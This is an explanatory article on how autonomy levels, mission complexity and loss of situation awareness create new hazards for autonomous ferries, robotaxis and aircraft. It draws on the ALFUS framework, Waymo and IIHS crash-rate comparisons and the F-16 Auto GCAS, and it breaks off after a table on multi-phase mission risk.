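# How autonomous vehicles, ships and aircraft create new risks through mission complexity and loss of situation awareness

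## What do autonomy, mission complexity and situation awareness mean?

An autonomous system chooses its own actions towards a goal and adapts to circumstances, for some or all of an operation. Examples include driverless cars, survey submarines, delivery drones and planetary rovers, as well as many fully crewed ships and aircraft for part of the time. The vehicle, vessel, aircraft or spacecraft that carries the autonomous functions is called a platform. Engineers give platforms work that is boring, dangerous or too fast for people. Platforms often do this work well, but they also introduce hazards that manual operation did not have. Two sources of these hazards recur on roads, at sea, in the air and in space: the growing complexity of the missions that people hand over, and a weaker understanding of events among crews and remote operators and in the machine's own model of its surroundings.

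A small electric ferry might carry a dozen passengers across a harbour channel, always between the same two quays and in clear weather. *NTNU Centre for Autonomous Marine Operations and Systems* (Utne, 2017) described plans for a driverless ferry much like this in Trondheim, Norway. If the coastguard asks the ferry one night to help search for someone who has fallen overboard, in the dark and with other vessels crossing the same water, its mission and setting change while its hull, motors, sensors and software stay the same.

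### Automation and autonomy

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act, in an integrated way, to achieve its assigned goals. Huang, Messina and Albus argue that freedom from human intervention is a poor measure of autonomy by itself, because the difficulty of the task and the environment also matters. Their example is a washing machine, which needs no attention during a wash, yet few engineers would credit it with much autonomy. ALFUS came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2003 with government laboratories, the military and their contractors.

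An autonomous system, such as a ferry, chooses how to achieve goals that others set for it. Its abilities also have to work together. A good camera and a good route planner give a ferry little autonomy if the planner does not use what the camera detects.

Automation carries out a fixed sequence or holds some quantity at a set value. The trade magazine Marine Technology News quotes a strict test for distinguishing it from autonomy, under which a vehicle on a pre-planned mission becomes autonomous only when an unplanned event forces it to make a decision. By that test, the ferry is automatic while it follows a stored track and its thrusters correct for the current. It becomes autonomous when a kayak drifts into the channel and the software has to choose between slowing down, passing behind the kayak and waiting at the quay. A boat can therefore be autonomous for only part of a crossing, which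 makes it hard to give it a permanent label, but the test matches how these systems behave.

### Why platforms with a crew count

*Risk management of autonomous marine systems and operations* (Utne, Sørensen and Schjølberg, 2017) uses "autonomous" for vessels with people on board as well as for the uncrewed vehicles the word usually brings to mind. Offshore oil and gas rigs and many specialised ships use dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs the thrusters to hold the vessel in place. These vessels are crewed, but some of their control functions can already be called autonomous, and the potential for a major accident is large. The sources of new risk the paper lists apply with or without a crew. Engineers lack knowledge of such systems and experience of operating them, and they find it hard to verify that the systems will perform safely.

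ALFUS, by contrast, covers only unmanned systems, so a vehicle that can run with or without a driver falls under the framework only while it runs without one. The ferry would fall outside it as soon as a skipper took the controls, which is when some of the problems start. Utne therefore adapted NIST's definition of autonomy to cover both crewed and uncrewed platforms, with the uncrewed ones as a subcategory. This wider definition is better for studying risk, but it includes nearly every modern ship, so it needs some way to express how much the machine is doing.

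The Norwegian researchers use four levels of autonomy for that purpose. Each level describes how people and machine divide sensing, deciding and acting at a given moment. The table follows Utne's version and adds the ferry.

| Level | Division of work | Marine examples | The ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic operation (remote control) | The operator directs and controls all functions; some of them run from a preset program | Remotely operated underwater vehicle on a subsea inspection | A person steers while an autopilot holds the heading |
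| 2. Management by consent | The system recommends actions and prompts the operator at important points; it performs many functions alone once the operator delegates them | Dynamic positioning; underwater robot inspecting with a support vessel nearby | The software proposes a departure time and a track, and the operator approves them |
| 3. Semi-autonomous operation (management by exception) | The system acts by itself where a person would be too slow; the operator hears only of exceptions and can override or cancel within set time limits | Dynamic positioning; energy management; underwater robots in ocean monitoring | The ferry crosses and avoids traffic, and calls for attention when something is out of the ordinary |
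| 4. Highly autonomous operation | The system plans and replans the mission in an unstructured environment; the operator may receive progress reports | Underwater robot monitoring the ocean without a support vessel | The ferry receives a search area and works out, then revises, its own search pattern |

Dynamic positioning appears on two rows and underwater robots on three, because the level depends on the job and the support around it as much as on the hardware. Even at level 4, if the platform is crewed, a person still supervises and may step in. The scale has no level 5 for "fully autonomous". Sørensen told Marine Technology News that people in the field tend to avoid the term because the discussion turns philosophical.

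The level can also change during a mission. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues point out in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* that a ship may run at one level while leaving port, another in open water and a third while docking, and that different systems on board may be at different levels at the same time. An operator may also switch the ship from a high level to manual control, and a vessel on dynamic positioning relies on someone being there to do so when the control system cannot handle a situation. *High reliability management and control operator risks in autonomous marine systems* (2019) compares underwater robotics with dynamic positioning and reports multiple operational states that vary across two or three levels, with significantly different risks in each. On the night of the search, the ferry might leave the quay at level 3, drop to level 1 while a skipper steers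 it between two fishing boats, and return to level 3 on open water. At each change, the skipper and the software could be working from different assumptions about who is steering.

Some researchers do not accept numbered levels of autonomy. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ships), prefer to treat autonomy as either present or absent, and to describe separately which functions it covers and under which conditions it is safe. *Levels of autonomy for ships* keeps the word "levels" but separates "full" from "constrained" autonomy, and finds constrained autonomy more relevant to ships today. The criticism is reasonable, because a coastguard officer cannot tell from "Level 3" whether a ferry can detect a swimmer. The levels are still a useful shorthand for how people and machines share the work,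 provided nobody reads them as grades of ability.

### Three axes, one of them the mission

The ALFUS framework scores a system on three axes: human independence (how little the system relies on people), environmental complexity (how difficult its surroundings are) and mission complexity (how demanding its job is). In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" refers only to the first axis, and the other two describe the context. Workshop participants asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. Huang and colleagues accept that the two might well get the same number, but say the number means little unless one also knows the missions and environments behind it.

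Human independence has the most concrete measures. They include the share of mission time an operator spends interacting with the system, the share of the plan a person prepares in advance, the operator's workload, and how detailed the operator's orders are, from "carry out this mission" to commands for a single motor.

The framework's proposed measure of environmental complexity is the number of choices open to the machine divided by the number of correct ones, meaning those that meet the task's objectives. A robot in the middle of a wide flat field can go anywhere, so the ratio is 1. If no correct choice exists, the complexity is infinite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ferry's software can choose from 36 headings. On the afternoon crossing, 18 of them might bring the boat acceptably closer to the quay, which gives a ratio of 2. During the search, other boats, shallows and the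 swimmer's possible position might leave only 3 correct headings, which raises the ratio to 12. The framework also includes a separate rating of difficulty, because a railway line and a tunnel through rubble each offer a single way forward and so have the same ratio, though the tunnel is far harder to follow.

Mission complexity, the axis that matters most here, has four groups of measures.

The first, tactical behaviour and tasking, covers how many layers of subtasks a mission has, how many decisions the system must make and how they depend on one another, how many tasks run at once, and how much precision and knowledge the tasks require. The afternoon crossing consists of leaving, crossing and docking, one after the other. The search adds sweeping an area, lighting the water, keeping clear of other boats and approaching a person without injuring them, and several of these happen at once.

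The second group is collaboration, which ranges from none to cooperation on the whole mission with some understanding of its intent. It also includes the number of channels over which systems share data. The ferry doesn't need to cooperate with anyone by day, but at night it has to divide the water with the lifeboat and update the division as both move.

The planning and analysis group covers how much variation in the mission a system can handle, what percentage of the mission it can perform without a prepared plan, and how well it weighs benefit against risk. A timetable sets nearly everything about the crossing in advance, but nobody can plan the search that way because each sighting changes where it makes sense to look.

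The fourth group is situation awareness, which covers how far the system's understanding reaches in space (its own interior, the immediate surroundings, the whole operation) and in time (what is happening, what it means, what will follow). The framework therefore treats awareness as part of mission complexity. A mission that requires an understanding of more vessels, over a wider area and further ahead, is more complex for that reason alone. The two sources of hazard are linked because handing over a harder mission usually means demanding more awareness from the person or system expected to have it.

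To apply the framework, an analyst divides the mission into subtasks, scores each one on every measure, weights the scores and averages them up to the level of the whole mission. In the worked example, a military vehicle moving to a stand-off position gets 6 with a weight of 1 and 8 with a weight of 1.2, so the composite is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. But Huang and colleagues warn against averaging when one ability depends on another. A system with weak perception may be unable to support complex tactical behaviour however good its planner is, and the lower score should then be used for both. If the ferry's planning deserved an 8 and its night-time perception a 3, the average of 5.5 would overstate its ability to search, and its score for the search should be 3.

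ALFUS works better as a vocabulary than as a measuring instrument. The 2007 volume leaves many scales undefined, and the axes overlap, since every mission takes place in some environment. The workshops also failed to settle whether a mission is equally complex for a person and a machine. One side held that the requirements are identical whoever does the work, while the other replied that people and machines break a task into different parts. Both are partly right. A person and a machine searching for a swimmer must achieve the same result, but a lookout who hears a shout and turns her head performs different subtasks from a thermal camera and a classifier.

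### Situation awareness in a person and in a machine

The standard account of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who formally defined the term in 1988. Her account has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation and their current state. Comprehension is combining them to understand what they mean for one's goals. Projection is anticipating what those elements will do next. Awareness in this sense is a state of knowledge, separate from the looking and listening that produce it. It is also separate from the decision that follows, so a skipper can understand a situation fully and still choose badly.

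The skipper of the searching ferry notices a white light low on the water to port and a radar echo at the same bearing (perception). She concludes that it is a small boat lying still, probably with its crew leaning over the side to look for the swimmer (comprehension). She expects the boat to stay where it is and its crew not to notice the ferry, so she plans to pass wide and slowly (projection). Each level builds on the one before, so if she had missed the light, the other two would not have followed. She could also have seen the light but mistaken it for a mooring buoy.

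*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), the terminology volume of the NIST work, applies the same three levels to unmanned systems. Machine situation awareness then means the system's own detection, interpretation and prediction, and does not imply consciousness. Huang describes how, at the first level, software groups single points into lines, lines into surfaces, surfaces into objects, and objects into units according to their positions and movements. People rarely have to think about these steps. For the ferry, a cluster of warm pixels becomes an outline and then an object. Comprehension means assigning that object to a class, such as "vessel", and relating it to the task. Projection means extending its track over the next half minute or so. The system has no counterpart to the skipper's guess that the other crew are looking down into the water unless a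 designer provided one.

A machine also has to monitor itself, since salt on the camera lens, a drifting position fix or a battery draining faster than expected are all part of the situation. Utne and colleagues write that at low levels of autonomy, awareness of a ship's surroundings and condition depends on fairly simple alarms and the operator. At high levels, it is to a large extent "transferred" to the system. That word is slightly misleading, because a skipper can quickly stop paying attention, and nothing guarantees that the software will monitor everything she did.

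Supervisory control lies between the extremes. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed. Intervening often means a takeover, in which control passes from the system to the person. People tend to perform a task worse when they have to take it over from automation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mode confusion is a narrower problem, in which a person has a false belief about which automatic mode is active or who has control. For example, the skipper may think the ferry is holding position while it is still following its search track.

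Critics argue that the concept of situation awareness is circular, because investigators infer that a pilot lost it from his wrong response and then use the loss to explain that response. Defenders answer that researchers can measure awareness and test whether the measure predicts performance, so the concept could be proved wrong. That answer holds for experiments, but in an accident report "loss of situation awareness" explains something only if there is evidence, apart from the bad outcome, of what the person had noticed and believed.

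### Hazard, risk, reliability and safety

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a person in the water close to turning propellers. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Utne gives two ways to describe risk. In the older one, from Kaplan and Garrick, risk is a list of triplets, each made up of an undesired event (e), its probability (p) and its consequences (c). In the newer one, from Aven, the analyst describes events, consequences and a measure of uncertainty, all conditional on the background knowledge (k) behind the assessment. For autonomous systems, this knowledge is often the weak part. The *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (eds. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, 2019) notes that past software failures do not indicate future behaviour as past hardware failures can, so analysts cannot simply compute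 an expected frequency from past failures.

Reliability is the ability to perform a specified function under stated conditions for a stated time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. People use the two words almost interchangeably, which causes limited problems for a pump or a valve but is a serious mistake for autonomous systems.

Suppose the ferry's designers told the detection software to ignore floating objects less than half a metre across, because gulls and loose buoys kept stopping the boat for no reason. This is sensible on the daily crossing. During the search, however, the camera records the swimmer's head, the software discards it as too small, the planner finds clear water, the thrusters respond correctly, and the ferry runs the swimmer down. Every component met its specification, so the ferry was reliable but unsafe. Conversely, a ferry that returns to the quay at the first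 doubtful sensor reading is unreliable as transport but quite possibly safe.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose work Utne and colleagues build on, explains accidents of this kind as failures of control. A system's behaviour must stay within safety constraints, and an accident happens when control is inadequate or nothing enforces a constraint. Here the missing constraint was something like "during a search, treat every small floating object as a person".

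ALFUS includes a related hypothesis that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the system has. Huang and colleagues postulate this without testing it. The ferry's capability stayed the same between afternoon and night, but a gap opened because the mission required more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some risk may remain even without a gap.

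### Operating limits, safe stops and help from a distance

Designers try to keep that gap closed by specifying a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed for, such as places, speeds, weather and traffic. *Learning to Swim* (2021) defines a ship's domain as all the conditions under which its autonomous system can operate safely, and proposes basing the limits on regulation as well as technology. For the ferry, the domain might be this one channel, in daylight, with visibility above a kilometre and only light traffic. The search falls outside nearly all of these conditions. A person or the software must also notice when the boat has left its domain, which is harder than listing the conditions because fog can set in gradually.

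When a system cannot continue its mission, it should try to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state and often a stop. The term is most familiar from driverless cars, where it may mean pulling over and halting. A boat drifts if it shuts down its motors, so the ferry might instead return to the nearest quay or hold position under power, which requires working thrusters and a good position fix. Holding position may be suitable in the afternoon but wrong at night, when it keeps the propellers turning close to a swimmer. "Minimal" therefore means the least risk available in the circumstances, and the designers have to work out in advance what that is for each kind of mission.

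The other recourse is a person somewhere else, who can either steer the vehicle (remote driving) or advise it while the onboard system steers (remote assistance). An operator ashore who steers the ferry through a video link is driving it remotely. An operator who looks at the thermal image, confirms that the warm spot is a swimmer and leaves the approach to the software is assisting. A two-second delay on the link could make a remote driver miss a gap between two boats. An operator who is only assisting could probably tolerate that delay, as long as the ferry can keep itself safe while it waits for an answer.

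Older sources use other terms for steering from a distance, and use them inconsistently. Huang uses "remote control" when the operator watches the vehicle directly, as with a model boat, and "teleoperation" when the operator relies on data from the vehicle's sensors. In the four-level scheme, "remote control" is the label for level 1, while Utne and colleagues put "teleoperation" beside level 2. An operator ashore with a video screen and a joystick is teleoperating by Huang's definition, but is at level 1 by the description in the table.

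## Where do autonomous systems match or beat people, and what do the comparisons leave out?

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The software does all the driving, and people assist it remotely when a situation is unclear. The taxis' crash record is the best-documented case of an autonomous system doing a job better than the people who usually do it. Researchers compare the taxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places, and the human rate is the harder one to estimate.

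### Building a human benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. The paper is Waymo's own research and passed peer review. Its crash data come from mandatory company reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and its mileage comes from Waymo. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage estimates from state records. It includes only the types of vehicle and road that matched the taxis' work in each location, which excluded freeways.

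A comparison of crash rates between robotaxis and human drivers has to count crashes the same way for both. Waymo's safety data page gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A company's record of its own fleet counts each of its vehicles that crashed, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles too. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the taxis with the lower number would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.

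The benchmark also has to account for where in a city the taxis drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and that the taxis do three quarters of their driving downtown. The right benchmark is then 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles, even if the citywide average is different. Kusano and colleagues weighted the human crash rates this way, area by area.

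People also fail to report many crashes to police, including an estimated 32% of injury crashes, according to NHTSA. To account for these, the researchers divided the human injury rate by 0.68, the estimated share of injury crashes that are reported, which raised the rate by nearly half.

Compared with this benchmark, the taxis had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. Kusano and colleagues also sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, fewer involving a single vehicle, and fewer that followed from an earlier collision. The taxis did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types,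 but the rarest types had too few crashes to detect a moderate increase.

Waymo has since extended the same comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The table gives Waymo's injury crash counts for the main crash types.

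| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

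Every crash type in the table is rarer for Waymo than for human drivers, but by very different amounts, so the mix differs. Front-to-rear crashes would make up about a sixth of injury crashes with human drivers, but they make up nearly half of Waymo's.

### An outside study, and a puzzle about San Francisco

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published its own comparison in July 2026 as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It dealt with unreported crashes differently, leaving the human figures as the police recorded them and reducing the driverless figures to make the two comparable.

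The researchers began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's costly sensors and well-known brand. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

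IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares only Waymo with human drivers, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the type studied per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

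The sorting relied on judgement, so Teoh and colleagues checked it against signs of police involvement in the reports. These appeared in 68% of the incidents coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of the rest. Together, the percentages suggest that police were involved in about 180 incidents, slightly more than the 159 counted, although Teoh and colleagues concluded that their count was probably too high. The error hardly affects the result, because if Waymo's share rose in proportion, its crash rate would still be about 64% below the human one.

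The differences between cities are harder to explain. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo's own figures show a larger benefit in San Francisco. The study also found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles. In Austin, the taxis did slightly worse than people, but that result is based on two crashes. The table compares the rates per million miles.

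| Comparison | Phoenix: people / Waymo | San Francisco: people / Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all police-reportable crashes | 4.63 / 1.10 (−76%) | 2.40 / 1.56 (−35%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 1.33 / 0.25 (−81%) | 1.27 / 0.31 (−76%) |
| Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 | 1.95 / 0.56 (−71%) | 6.71 / 0.67 (−90%) |

Much of the gap in the first row comes from the data on human drivers. Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, and California's threshold is $1,000, so more of Phoenix's minor crashes appear in police records. The two cities are almost level for injury crashes, where the damage threshold should matter less, but that row includes only seven Waymo crashes in Phoenix and five in San Francisco.

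The benchmarks for San Francisco's human drivers in the last two rows differ by a factor of more than five. In Phoenix, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between the two benchmarks, since 1.33 / 0.68 is about 1.96. In San Francisco the same correction gives a factor of only 1.87. Geography probably explains most of the rest. The benchmark from Teoh and colleagues covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo's choice is better in principle, because dense streets have more crashes, but it requires estimates of how far people drive in each small area. Teoh and colleagues avoided even county-level mileage because of the assumptions it would need. Both methods find that the taxis crash less often than human drivers in San Francisco, but the 35% and 90% figures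 both depend a good deal on the choice of benchmark.

### What gets into the count

The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but it relies on crash descriptions that companies wrote and partly redacted, and on mileage that Waymo supplied. It would be hard for Waymo to conceal an injury crash, since NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent, but no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Still, if Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its true crash rate would be only 10% higher than the published one, far too little to explain an advantage of this size.

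The correction for unreported crashes has a larger effect. Without it, Waymo's overall human benchmark for injury crashes would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes would drop from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures don't need this correction and show about the same reduction as the injury figures, which is good reason to believe the overall result.

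The 95% reduction in serious injuries is less certain. It is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If five such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%.

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police databases count only vehicles that made contact with someone or something. For example, it would omit a crash in which a taxi stops abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a third car. The exclusion is fair because the human figures have the same gap. But it matters particularly for new hazards, because the comparison cannot detect this kind of hazard, whether or not the car responsible has a driver.

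Both studies also exclude freeways, and Waymo says the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher at night, so this may make the taxis look worse if they work more at night than the average driver.

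Of the 64 Waymo taxis in the IIHS crash sample, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues accept this as one reason for the low injury rate. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. This is a convincing defense of the size of the safety gain, but it doesn't account for the extra traffic that empty cars create. If the injury rate per mile is 82% lower, taxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased, though congestion could get worse long before that.

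The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, as well as old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's taxis, over 25 million miles, had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. Neither IIHS nor Waymo has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

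Crash rates leave out harm that involves no crash, such as an ambulance arriving late because of a stationary taxi. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* points to taxis that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles or parked in bike lanes.

### Are there enough deaths to compare?

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone. In the areas the IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect 1.1 involvements in the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

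If no event occurs in N miles, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 3/N. The rule assumes that events happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, so the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). The upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/N.

If a fleet drove 220 million miles, somewhat less than Waymo's current total, without a death, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 3 / 220,000,000, or about 1.4 per 100 million miles. The zero is only an illustration, since Waymo's published comparison does not separate deaths from serious injuries. The bound is below the human figure of 2.2, so this record would be decent evidence that the fleet was safer than average. It would not show how much safer, because the true rate could be anything from almost zero to about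 60% of the human one.

The conclusion could also depend on a single fatal crash, whoever caused it. With one such crash, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4.7/N, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is the same as the rate for human drivers. With two, the bound is 2.9. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. Millions of miles with an older version are only indirect evidence about the current one.

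Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that people already have, but the method can't reveal kinds that human drivers never had.

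### A fighter aircraft that saves its pilot

The strongest case on a crewed platform is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control for only a few seconds and entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014. It is designed to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). They can happen when a pilot blacks out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates so closely on a target that he forgets the aircraft's altitude.

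Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to continually predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. In one case, a student lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had already begun the recovery when he came round and pulled harder himself.

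Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, also a developer, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the difference may only mean that one count is older. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will begin to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers too.

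Unlike a crash rate, a count of saves isn't measured against mileage or flying hours, and each save depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. That judgement is usually easy when an unconscious pilot is diving at the ground, but not always. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot who blacked out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. His aircraft had no Auto GCAS. He woke up after repeated radio calls from his wingman and flew home. If the system had been on board and had pulled him up a little lower down, the incident might have been recorded as a save.

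Even if a few of the saves are doubtful, the case for the system is strong. The task is narrow and requires little information about the world, and by the time the system acts, the pilot has often lost situation awareness altogether. The designers also tried to limit the hazards that the system might add. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command lists a requirement that it activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision, since an unexpected 5-g pull could itself be dangerous.

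Auto GCAS still depends on GPS and a terrain database, and an error in either could make it pull up too late or for no reason. When another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor told NOWnews that people should not simply blame the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

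### Fewer crashes, some of them new

A machine can be much safer than people overall and still cause kinds of accidents that people do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles, while a driverless fleet has 2 of the familiar kinds and 0.5 of a new kind, perhaps because its software misreads some unusual object. The fleet's total of 2.5 is 75% lower, but a fifth of its crashes are of a kind that engineers could not have predicted from human crash records.

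Supporters of the fleet can reply that only the total number of crashes matters to those at risk, since being hit in a familiar way is no better for a pedestrian. If a regulator kept the fleet off the road until its makers had removed the new kind of crash, the delay would cause 7.5 extra crashes per million miles and prevent 0.5. Waymo makes a similar argument, citing modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

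If the crashes are about equally severe, the crash total is probably the best guide to whether these cars should replace human drivers on these roads. In the example, the new kind of crash would have to be 16 times as harmful as the others before the fleet did as much damage as people do (2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10).

The total is a worse guide when risk moves from one group to another. Suppose 0.1 of the original 10 crashes injured road workers, and all of the new kind do. Road workers then face at least five times their earlier risk, even though the city is safer overall, and they could fairly dispute that the lower total is what matters to those at risk. Timing can matter too, because cars that run the same software can all fail together, as when a power cut stranded Waymo taxis. A low yearly average is little help to an emergency service that has to handle a year's worth of failures in one night.

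The breakdown matters most when the fleet is about to face new roads, weather or tasks, because the figure of 0.5 holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. If the unusual object is ten times as common in the next city, crashes of the new kind rise to 5 per million miles and the total rises to 7. The fleet's advantage then falls from 75% to 30%, even though the car hasn't changed.

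## How does a more complex mission create new hazards?

A harbour ferry on a night search, or a survey submarine under an ice shelf, has more steps to complete than on a routine trip and meets more combinations of conditions. It often also depends on more people and machines and has less time to recover from a mistake.

### Phases and changes of mode

Suppose a mission succeeds only if every phase succeeds, and each phase succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A mission with n phases then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, a 5-phase mission succeeds about 95% of the time and a 20-phase mission about 82% of the time. The extra phases raise the chance of failure from about 5% to 18%, even though no single phase is harder.

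The ferry's daily crossing has three phases, while a search could easily have 20, counting each leg of the sweep and each approach to a possible sighting. Between phases the ferry may also change mode, with new speed limits, new sensor settings or a different person in control. Twenty phases have 19 such changes between them. If one change in 200 leaves in place an old setting that ruins the mission, the chance of success drops again, from 82% to about 74%. Engineers who test each phase separately will miss these errors, because they arise only when one phase follows another. For example, the ferry's rule to ignore small floating objects would be such an error if it stayed active during the search.

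### What the product rule misses

Multiplying the phases' success probabilities is valid only if the phases fail independently, but real phases share batteries, sensors, software and weather. Suppose the only possible fault is a badly fitted compass, which is present on 1% of departures and ruins every phase. Each phase then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole mission. For a mission with 20 phases, the product rule would greatly underestimate the success rate, at 82%.

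The same rule is too optimistic for backups. If a ferry has two position sensors that each fail on 1% of trips, and the failures are independent, the ferry loses both on one trip in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a software bug that stops both together, the ferry loses both on about one trip in 1,000.

Fleets have a similar problem when one cause can stop every vehicle at once. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of stopping in the road on any given day, and they stop independently, about 10 stop each day and rarely more than 20. If they all stop for the same reason, the average is still 10 a day, but none stops on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 stop on the other day.

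Early phases can also make later ones harder. For example, an underwater vehicle's position estimate drifts and its battery drains during a mission. If the chance of success falls steadily from 99% in the first phase to 95% in the twentieth, the chance of completing all twenty is only 54%.

### Conditions that combine

A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of components, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of components. The same is true of conditions such as fog, a weak battery, a lost radio link or a vessel on the wrong side of the channel.

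| Number (n) | Chance that n phases all succeed, at 99% each | Possible pairs among n components | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 82% | 190 | 1,140 |

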